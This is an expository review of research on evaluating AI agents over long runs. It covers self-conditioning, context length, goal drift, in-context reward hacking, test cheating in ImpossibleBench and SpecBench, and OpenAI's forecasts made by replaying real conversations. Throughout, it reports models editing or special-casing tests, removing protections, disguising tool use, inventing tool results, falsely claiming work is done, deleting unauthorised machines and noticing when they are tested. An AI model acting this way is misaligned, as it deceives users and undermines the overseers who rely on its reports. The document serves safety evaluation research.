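The estimate is too low because runs that pass the first stage are mostly those with the right type of server, which are likely to pass the second stage too. The milestone estimate will instead be too high if the tester prepares a tidy server but the agent would have left broken settings that cause trouble later.

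The tester can remove this bias by starting the second stage from servers that the agent itself set up successfully. In the example, 90% of these would be of the type it handles well, so the second stage would succeed 82% of the time, and 0.5 × 0.82 gives the correct 41%. But this works only if the agent sometimes passes the first stage. The Gemini models never passed it in ten attempts, so the later stages had to start from states that somebody else had prepared.

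## Experiments on growing context and tool feedback

In the server example, the agent's later success depended on a choice it had made earlier. As any run goes on, the context gets longer and fills up with the agent's own actions and mistakes, while the environment keeps responding to what the agent does. If an agent behaves worse at its hundredth call than at its first, the cause could be the length of the context, its contents or the environment's responses. Some researchers have tried to separate these by changing one, holding the others fixed and watching what the agent does next.

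A snapshot of the hundredth call in a real run includes every earlier reply, so a tester can use it to measure how the length and content of a realistic history affect the next output. The tester needs a live loop to see how the agent and its environment influence each other after that output, and usually also needs one to produce a realistic history.

### Errors in a running sum

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests models on a task that needs neither planning nor outside knowledge. The context contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives one word and must look up its value, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. If the total is 40 and the next word is worth −12, the right reply is 28.

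Five of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested got the first turn right almost every time. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its attempts. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach a 50% chance of at least one mistake, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. Reaching that chance within 15 turns implies an average accuracy below about 95.5% per turn. A snapshot of the first turn would therefore make these models look far more reliable than they are over a full run.

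The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting it as right if the model correctly added the new value to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. One early mistake therefore didn't make every later answer count as wrong. Accuracy still fell as the run went on.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is right, any loss of accuracy since the first turn must come from the longer context. If some are wrong and the length stays the same, any further loss must come from the errors. Both the longer context and the errors reduced accuracy, and the researchers call the effect of the errors self-conditioning.

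Larger models handled long histories better. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still dropped as the share of wrong answers in that history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this drop occurs because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

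Each of these measurements is itself a snapshot, because it scores one answer to a fixed history. Snapshots can therefore capture self-conditioning, where earlier errors lead a model to make more errors, as long as the tester includes realistic errors in the history. But the model did not produce these histories itself, and its real mistakes may be rarer or more plausible than the planted ones. The experiment shows that self-conditioning occurs, but not how quickly errors build up in natural runs.

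Self-conditioning disappeared when the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewarded getting the task right, which may weaken their tendency to continue a pattern. Another is that the program dropped their earlier reasoning from the context, so they approached each turn afresh. Asking ordinary models to work step by step did not remove self-conditioning. Deleting older turns helped, but that works only because the task needs nothing from earlier turns except the latest total.

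Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They estimate that something like it occurred in 48% of failures on a set of household tasks, 33% on a shopping task and 20% on research questions. These figures are much weaker evidence than the running-sum results. An agent may repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it, and nobody reran these tasks with the mistakes removed to check.

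### Length on its own

A long history can lower performance even when it contains no errors. According to *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), five models did between 13.9% and 85% worse on maths, question-answering and coding tasks as their input grew, even though they could find all the relevant information in it. Performance also fell when that information came immediately before the question.

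In agents, context length can affect refusals as well as skill. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) added up to 200,000 random tokens (the word pieces a model reads) after requests for harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to either 40% or 10% (the paper gives both figures). GPT-5's stayed high throughout.

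Grok 4 Fast's lower refusal rate didn't make it more dangerous in these tests, because it also became unable to do the tasks. At 200,000 tokens, it scored zero even on harmless ones. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks halved, so some of its extra refusals may reflect confusion more than caution. Hadeliya and colleagues also doubt that safety training caused all of them.

The kind of padding mattered too, even at the same length. Descriptions of other tasks hurt GPT-4.1-nano the most and passages of fiction the least. So padding a snapshot to a realistic length with arbitrary text could still give a tester the wrong answer.

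In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) found a case where a short interruption did a lot of harm but total length did almost none. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, worked through 400 ledger records one at a time. For each, it had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to flag the record as a duplicate instead. In 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, the count was never wrong.

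Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, and the count went wrong in all 20 runs. Inserting a list of the codes seen so far, meant to help the model spot duplicates, had the same effect. The published error rates imply that the first wrong count came after about 140 steps on average with the irrelevant text and about 50 with the list. The contexts at those points were much shorter than the ones the model had handled perfectly without interruptions, so total length can't explain the errors. The model probably miscounted because the new text came between its last count and the next one. The insertions affected copying and adding much less, and possibly not at all.

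The model's errors in spotting duplicates rose from 0.2% of steps in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. But it missed duplicates from 5 or 40 steps back no more often in the second half than in the first. The additional errors were missed duplicates from 150 or 300 steps back, most of which could occur only late in the run, and new codes that the model wrongly flagged as duplicates. The error rate therefore rose partly because the task became harder.

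### Inherited errors

A run can also go wrong without the agent becoming more prone to error. In a follow-up, Serval changed one count in the model's history to a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model's count was still 10 too high about 20 steps later. The model had added correctly to the wrong total at each step, so every new count would have been scored as correct under Sinha's turn-by-turn measure. When each later message included the true count, the model's count was correct again within two steps in all 20 runs.

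*LongDS-Bench* (2026) reports similar failures in agents that analyse data over many turns. It attributes 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's to problems specific to long interactions, most commonly a step that was correct in itself but relied on a wrong earlier result. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that agents fail on long tasks because they rarely notice or reverse their first mistake, not because they make more mistakes than on short tasks.

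That conclusion conflicts with self-conditioning as a general explanation of why long runs fail. Both could still be true of different agents, since self-conditioning disappeared in the reasoning models that Sinha's team tested. An inherited error also makes a snapshot harder to score, because the next step after the error may look sensible. The tester has to compare the result with the true state of the task, which the context may not contain.

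In coding, an agent's earlier mistakes also remain in the files. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same project. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. In one setting, 318 of 663 later failures (48%) were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code. An agent may see its earlier changes only when it opens the files, so a snapshot of the context alone would miss some of the mistakes.

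Peng and colleagues propose measuring such gaps by comparing a full run with the product of its stages' success rates, as in the milestone method. They define the "horizon residual" as

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

where P_expected is the product and P_observed is the success rate of full runs. Suppose an agent makes each of four repairs 80% of the time from a prepared starting point. Its expected success rate for all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, Γ is about 1.4. A positive value shows that full runs do worse than the stages predict, but not why. To find the cause, the tester can shorten the history in one set of reruns and repair the files in another.

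### Goal drift in a simulated investment fund

Copying an earlier pattern can also pull an agent away from its goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models act as portfolio managers at a fictional fund, where they could buy and sell shares in each simulated quarter. The instructions gave the agent a goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agent then received emails and news articles that pushed it towards the opposite goal but never ordered it to switch.

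The main drift score compares a run under pressure with a baseline run, in which the agent has the same goal but faces no pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into shares that fit its goal in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.2. A second score measures failures to act, such as keeping shares that it should have sold.

After 30 quarters of pressure, four models with the profit goal had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93. With the emissions goal, the scores were between 0.25 and 0.37. A stronger instruction to pursue only the assigned goal nearly eliminated the drift.

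In a harder test, the agent had instructions to pursue the opposite goal temporarily and then return to its real one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters on the opposite goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to buying the right shares in all 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. Its only lapse was keeping a few old shares in the most difficult conditions.

Arike and colleagues then tested length and content separately. They first replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower for nearly every model, so length wasn't the main cause. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies in the context.

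The researchers take this as evidence that agents drift by copying patterns in their own history, but call it only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant. It is also stronger evidence of copying than of a change in goals, because an agent that starts to write nonsense buys no shares and so gets a high drift score without having adopted the other goal.

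The environment's replies may also contribute. Once an agent begins to drift, the simulation sends it news articles that praise the new direction. A snapshot taken before the drift doesn't include this praise, and neither test isolates its effect.

### Drift inherited from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models under the same pressure: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with and without reasoning. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted from its goal over 30 quarters, while the older GPT-4o-mini did.

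The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning kept drifting, usually further than before. With reasoning, Gemini and Claude generally recognised the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a version with a temporary phase of 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 did so consistently.

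Part of this drift comes from the portfolio the model takes over from the other agent. Menon and colleagues score the shares an agent holds, so a model that takes over the wrong shares has a high drift score until it sells them. In the longer test, many models invested new money correctly but kept the old shares. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the instructions explicitly said that the budget included shares the fund already held.

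The borrowed prefix puts these models in a risky state that they almost never reached by themselves, so the result would badly overstate the risk for a model working alone. But the experiment is a fair test of a model that takes over from a weaker one, which can happen when several agents share a task.

Menon and colleagues also tested models with their own earlier actions in the context. A model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers replaced the profit goal in its original instructions, at the top of the context, with the emissions goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit, while Claude with reasoning and the GPT and Gemini models switched to the emissions goal. Replays of a real incident have shown a similar tendency to continue an earlier course of action. In Menon and colleagues' experiment, however, the change was not announced,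 so the history contradicted the instructions without explanation.

A direct test of whether models obey their instructions poorly predicted these results. When the instructions and a user's message set opposite goals from the start, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the instructions every time. Qwen3-235B followed them the next most often, although it was among the models most prone to inherit drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user, but reliably changed goals in the own-history test.

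The effect was also weaker in a second setting, where agents had to put insured patients first in a hospital queue while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. When models took over a drifting run under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task may have made it easier for models to return to the goal.

### Drift in coding agents

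In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested drift in live coding runs of 12 requests each. They put a rule in a project file and arguments against it in code comments. One rule was to save time by not rechecking a user's login before sensitive operations. According to a model that judged the runs, GPT-5 mini deliberately broke this rule in none of its ten runs at the first request, but in all ten by the ninth request. A snapshot of the first request would have suggested that the model always followed the rule.

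The requests were in random order, so harder requests at the end can't explain the rise. But the agent saw more of the hostile comments as the run went on, so length and content increased together. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke the same rule.

GPT-5 mini violated its instructions in ways that made the software more secure. Agents mostly followed the rule when it required security. Grok Code Fast 1's behavior was more worrying, because comments about the value of detailed data led it to break a rule that protected users' privacy.

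Drift can level off before a run ends. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that models' answers in rewriting tasks and simulated customer-service conversations moved away from the reference behaviour at first, but the gap then levelled off. Reminding the models of the goal made the gap settle at a lower level. If agents generally behave this way, a snapshot from late in a run could represent behaviour at many later points, but one from the start could not.

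### Side effects of feedback

Feedback from the environment can lead an agent to cause harm even if nobody wants it to. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of in-context reward hacking to 2024 work by Pan and colleagues. In this process, an agent tries something, sees the result and adjusts its next attempt. Over several cycles, it gets better at what the user asked for while its behaviour becomes less safe. The adjustment happens entirely through the agent's context, without any change to the model itself.

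This can happen in two ways. In output refinement, the agent rewrites the same kind of output in response to feedback. For example, Pan and colleagues had GPT-4 write tweets to attract more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. In policy refinement, the agent changes its plan. Wan and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to delete a list of tasks, finds that one is protected, and tries to remove the protection instead of leaving the task alone.

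Wan's team repeated both kinds of test. For tweets, they measured whether toxicity tended to rise from one cycle to the next, but not by how much. For tool use, they ran agents in a simulation where a language model invents the tools' replies, and had GPT-4 look for unsafe behaviour. Without any added defence, the results were:

| Model | Tweet series in which toxicity tended to rise | Tool-use runs with unsafe behaviour |
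|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.0% | 33.1% |

If toxicity went up and down at random, it would tend to rise in about half of the series, so GPT-3.5's 54.5% is barely above chance. The other three models show a clearer effect. The tool-use figures are harder to interpret because they don't separate unsafe behaviour caused by feedback from unsafe behaviour that would have happened without it. All four models are also old.

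For a snapshot to predict the toxicity of an agent's fifth tweet, its context would need to include the four earlier tweets and the engagement each received. Each tweet depends on the response to the one before, so the tester has to run the loop to get this history.

The feedback can also come from the model itself. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one model writes an essay, grades it, and revises it in response to its own comments. The researchers count it as reward hacking if the model's grades move away from those of human readers, even if the essay does no harm. A snapshot that relied on the model's own grade would not detect this divergence.

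### Feedback from failed calls and tests

Some responses to feedback show up in the next call. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on small models often repeat a tool request that has just failed. Telling them not to repeat it didn't help. A warning that quotes the failed request puts the same text back into the context, which makes the model more likely to produce it again. Preventing the model from producing the identical request worked better, and it then wrote genuinely different ones. A snapshot taken just after the error message would show the first repetition, but only a longer run could show whether the agent eventually stops repeating the request.

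Newer and larger models also react to misleading feedback. *COBALT* (2026) gave models results from incorrect tests while they were writing code. The models couldn't change the tests, but even the latest ones often changed their code to pass them. This may not all be reward hacking, since a failing test gives a programmer some reason to think the code is wrong.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this ambiguity by telling agents that the written specification takes priority over the tests. They then changed the tests to conflict with the specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating, for example by editing a test or writing code that recognises it. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when the researchers had changed one expected result, and 54% of the time when they had added a test that contradicted an existing one.

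In the same study, allowing several submissions and reporting the failed tests after each raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. It also raised the pass rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%. Most of the cheating therefore didn't depend on repeated submissions, although an agent may well make many calls before it submits anything.

Letting agents flag a task for a human and stop had a much larger effect. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A snapshot that leaves the option out could greatly overstate how often some agents cheat in a system that offers it.

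Cheating also depends on how long and difficult the task is. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that agents with tools exploited flaws more often when a task had more linked steps. Some models never did so on standard tasks but did on harder versions. Simple fixes to the environment reduced the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The same agent can therefore look safe or unsafe depending on which flaws the tester leaves in the environment.

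In some systems, a program outside the model also uses the feedback. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build 30 programs, from small data readers to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. A separate program ran the agent repeatedly and used the scores on the visible tests to decide which versions to develop or keep.

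More attempts didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores. The gap grew in several settings, but stayed fairly flat for one method that always kept the best-scoring version so far. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but they found few deliberate exploits. Most of the gap came from features that worked separately but failed together, which is often just poor programming.

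In the most extreme deliberate case, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Its first version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another version looked up stored answers to the visible tests and passed 97% of those but none of the hidden ones. The surrounding program selected the second version because it scored higher on the visible tests. A snapshot could have shown how often the model writes such a shortcut, but only the full loop showed that the surrounding program would select it.

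## Forecasting misbehaviour by replaying real conversations

Researchers built most of the situations in the tests described so far. A company that already has a model in use can test a new model before release on its users' past conversations, which are more realistic. It can use the results to forecast how often the new model will misbehave, then check the forecast once people are using it.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast misbehaviour at OpenAI by replaying real conversations with models behind ChatGPT. They call the method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

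### From replayed conversations to a forecast

The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and remove everything after each one. The new model writes the next response, and a grading model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecast for each kind is the share of responses that show it. After the release, the same grading model checks real conversations with the new model.

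Let p(h) be the chance that the new model misbehaves when its context is h. Then

forecast = average of p(h) over contexts from conversations with the old model

outcome = average of p(h) over contexts from conversations with the new model

Apart from sampling noise, the forecast rate and the rate in the product are equal if users bring both models the same mix of conversations and the new model behaves the same way in the replay as in the product. Both rates depend on the same graders, so a grader that misses half of all cases would halve both and leave the forecast looking just as accurate.

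Because the conversations are a random sample, the forecast also reflects how often risky states come up, unlike a score on the snapshot benchmark b3. It doesn't cover what happens after the model replies, such as whether a user acts on a false answer.

A "response" means everything the model does before the user's next turn. In a simple chat, that is often a single call, so the test is close to a pure snapshot. A coding agent may make a long series of tool requests before it replies, so the same test becomes a mid-run start.

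The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 are with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The categories of misbehaviour range from harassment and sexual content to kinds of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

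Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the second set.

### Which way the rates moved, and how far

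Knowing whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common helps with release decisions. OpenAI's usual test for disallowed content uses "challenging prompts", real conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). Across all kinds of misbehaviour, including those for which no challenging prompts exist, deployment simulation was right 84% of the time.

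Three of the challenging prompts' six failures concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change each time. Without these three cases, the replay scores nine out of ten and the challenging prompts score seven, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, a test that always returns zero can't be used to warn of a change, and the replay did detect the changes in extremism.

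Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates of misbehaviour was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always about a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

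The registered test confirmed that the forecasts brought no overall gain over the previous rates (p = 0.66). They did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but some of the misses were large. These are some of the rates, per 100,000 responses:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
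| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best in the first row, where it predicted that a common form of deception would triple. The last two rows outweighed that success in the overall score.

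Williams and colleagues emphasise that the forecasts beat the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the forecasts because it includes only categories where the previous rate is wrong by at least that much, and nobody knows before a release which categories those will be. The forecasts also beat rates estimated from the challenging prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

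Forecasting is hard partly because the real rates keep changing. In the median category, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next. Updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this variation.

### The calculator-hacking miss

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming the rate had not changed from GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of about three.

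Chance can't explain a miss of this size. If the researchers replayed all of their roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases. With so few cases, the underlying rate in the replay could plausibly be between 0.3 and 4.4 per 100,000, which is still far below 35.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations. That gives three rates:

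- A is the rate for GPT-5.4 replayed on conversations with GPT-5.2, which is the forecast.
- B is the rate for GPT-5.4 replayed on conversations with GPT-5.4.
- C is the rate for GPT-5.4 in real use.

The total error is then a product of two ratios:

A / C = (A / B) × (B / C)

A and B use the same model and replay software, so any difference between them, called the prefix error, comes from the conversations. B and C use the same model and the same kind of conversations, so a difference between them, called the environment error, comes from how the replay imitates the product.

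The largest prefix error in any category was a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, B was therefore at most 2.5 × 1.7, or about 4.3 per 100,000, so the environment error was a factor of at least eight. GPT-5.4 showed calculator hacking at most about an eighth as often in replay as in real use, even when the replayed conversations were of the kind it had really had.

Environment errors also accounted for most of the error in the other large misses. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replayed responses with different software from the real product's, a mismatch they have since fixed. Calculator hacking would be especially sensitive to this mismatch because it requires a working browser tool that the model uses as it normally would. A replay also can't easily restore a web page or an outside service to its state during the original conversation.

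The two errors can also cancel out. If the old conversations halve the estimated rate and the replay software doubles it, the forecast will be exactly right, and a tester who only compares forecasts with outcomes won't notice either error.

The small prefix error is encouraging for anyone who has to use borrowed prefixes. In the goal-drift experiments, a weaker model's history caused several newer models to drift from their goals. Here, the older model's replies changed the rates by a factor of 2.5 at most, probably because GPT-5.2 is closely related to GPT-5.4 and behaves acceptably in nearly all of its conversations. Users might make different requests of a much more capable model, and the researchers warn that their results don't cover such a jump in capability. They also think that using only the most recent conversations would have reduced the prefix error.

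### Simulating more than one turn

Williams and colleagues also tried letting the simulated conversations continue for several turns, but in preliminary experiments this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. They give no figures, so it is unclear how large an effect they could have missed.

The result is not very surprising, because the single-response forecast already covers long conversations. A message sampled from the twentieth turn comes with 19 turns of history. Simulating further turns would help mainly where the new model's replies lead users to take the conversation in a different direction than they did with the old model. The prefix error, which includes this effect, was fairly small, and an improvement of that size would be hard to detect when environment errors were several times larger.

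Later turns may still matter. The graders score one response at a time, so the forecast is a rate per response and doesn't measure how many conversations contain at least one bad response. The experiments also concern chat, so they are weak evidence about a coding agent that has to work with its earlier changes to the files.

Results from simulated conversations can also differ from those in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August report on updated ChatGPT models, describes a test in which a deliberately difficult simulated user holds long conversations about self-harm. GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable responses 90.1% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. Yet trials in the live product showed no increase in undesirable responses on this topic. OpenAI is investigating the difference. Both results could be correct, because the test concentrates on hard cases that may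 be too rare in ordinary use to affect the overall rate.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

To replay a coding agent's work, a tester also has to supply the files, servers and network services the agent was using. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would risk the damage the test is supposed to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead used a tool simulator, which is a language model that generates the results of tool requests.

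They took about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with GPT-5.4 as a coding agent and replayed the final response with GPT-5.5. The tool simulator, itself based on GPT-5.4, had four aids:

- It could read the original run. If the new model makes the same tool request as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including any temporary fault. Such faults matter because unexpected failures often lead agents to misbehave.
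- It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where it could run commands and observe what they really did.
- It could search a database of tool requests and results from other conversations to see what a typical result looks like.
- It could read from network services but not change anything on them.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model (the judge) the shared prefix followed by two versions of the final response, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would pick the simulated version half the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four. Each aid they tested also helped by itself.

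A score of 49.5% shows that this particular judge, based on GPT-5.4, could hardly tell the difference. Later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge gave 42% and 42.6%, perhaps because a stronger judge notices more, though the models under test had changed too. The original run also helps least when the new model acts differently from the old one, which may be when a new kind of misbehaviour is most likely to appear.

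A better check is to compare the replay's rates of misbehaviour with the real ones. OpenAI reports that when researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding work, the rates matched "just about, within error bars". So the environment error that ruined the calculator-hacking forecast seems manageable even when an agent makes many tool requests. This comparison checks only the environment, though. The replay also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the researchers don't compare that prediction with what happened.

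### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI now includes replay results in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Few of these forecasts have a published outcome.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warned that its chat forecasts sometimes had "significant biases". In coding, it put the rate of severe misbehaviour at 0.01% for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) later stated that the GPT-5.5 chat forecasts couldn't be fairly checked because the method had changed too much. For harassment, the forecast fell from 56 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.5 in April to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, yet the July card reported no significant difference between the two models in this category. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from a change in measurement.

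The GPT-5.6 card checks the replay itself by running GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and similar misbehaviour, and several errors in the second group were too large to be chance. This check measures only the environment error, so it doesn't test whether old conversations predict a new model's behaviour.

The closest thing to a confirmed forecast comes from coding agents. The replay suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one real case, an employee had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. OpenAI found "increases of similar magnitude"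 when it monitored employees' real use. The agreement is encouraging, but the card gives no rates for real use. Some of the replayed work also came from employees using an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast didn't rely entirely on the old model's traffic.

For the next major model, the replay instead showed less misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two models on the same 54,218 coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference too large to be chance. Minor misbehaviour also fell, from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%, though Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often. The card's main comparison is between two simulations and includes no rate from real use. GPT-5.4 still seems to be the only release for which OpenAI has published both the real rates and numerical forecasts fixed before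 anyone saw the outcomes.

### Whether models can tell a replay from real use

Models often recognise that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Williams and colleagues compared real conversations, replayed ones and a set of conventional tests, using GPT-5.2 and three measures:

| Measure | Real use | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model judges the record to be a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
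| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| The model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The alignment-test figures in the second row cover only tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating. The replay's figures were within a factor of 2.6 of those from real use on all three measures. On the first measure, the replay's figure was 5.1%, almost the same as for real conversations.

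The format of the conventional tests often revealed that they were tests, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". A replay avoids such clues because a real user wrote the request. But in this experiment GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, so the result doesn't show whether a model would notice that another model had written the earlier replies.

The coding replays of GPT-6 Astra are less reassuring, because its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from several models, so part of the gap may reflect a tendency of Astra that would also appear in real use. OpenAI also reports that reasoning about grading and monitoring was almost equally common in production and in the replay.

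Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol when every task in which either model voiced suspicion of a test was excluded. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it had spotted the test, but the exclusion misses any suspicion a model doesn't write down. According to the same card, Astra's reasoning is less revealing than its predecessor's. Replays still seem harder to recognise as tests than scenarios written for testing. In scenarios by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, Astra voiced awareness of a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much it reasoned.

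### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

Forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They are useful for a rough picture of misbehaviour rates but are weak evidence for choosing between two models.

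Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and found that misbehaviour rates in replayed public chats had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates on a logarithmic scale. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate, although the models that wrote the original replies couldn't have shown it. A misbehaviour can therefore appear in a replay even when the prefix contains no trace of it.

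Forecasts from WildChat were much worse for the six categories most connected with agents, such as misreporting tool results or claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times those in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 times that they report for all eight kinds of misalignment, including these six, so it seems safe to conclude only that the errors were larger in the agent-related categories. That is plausible because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and few involve anything like an agent's work.

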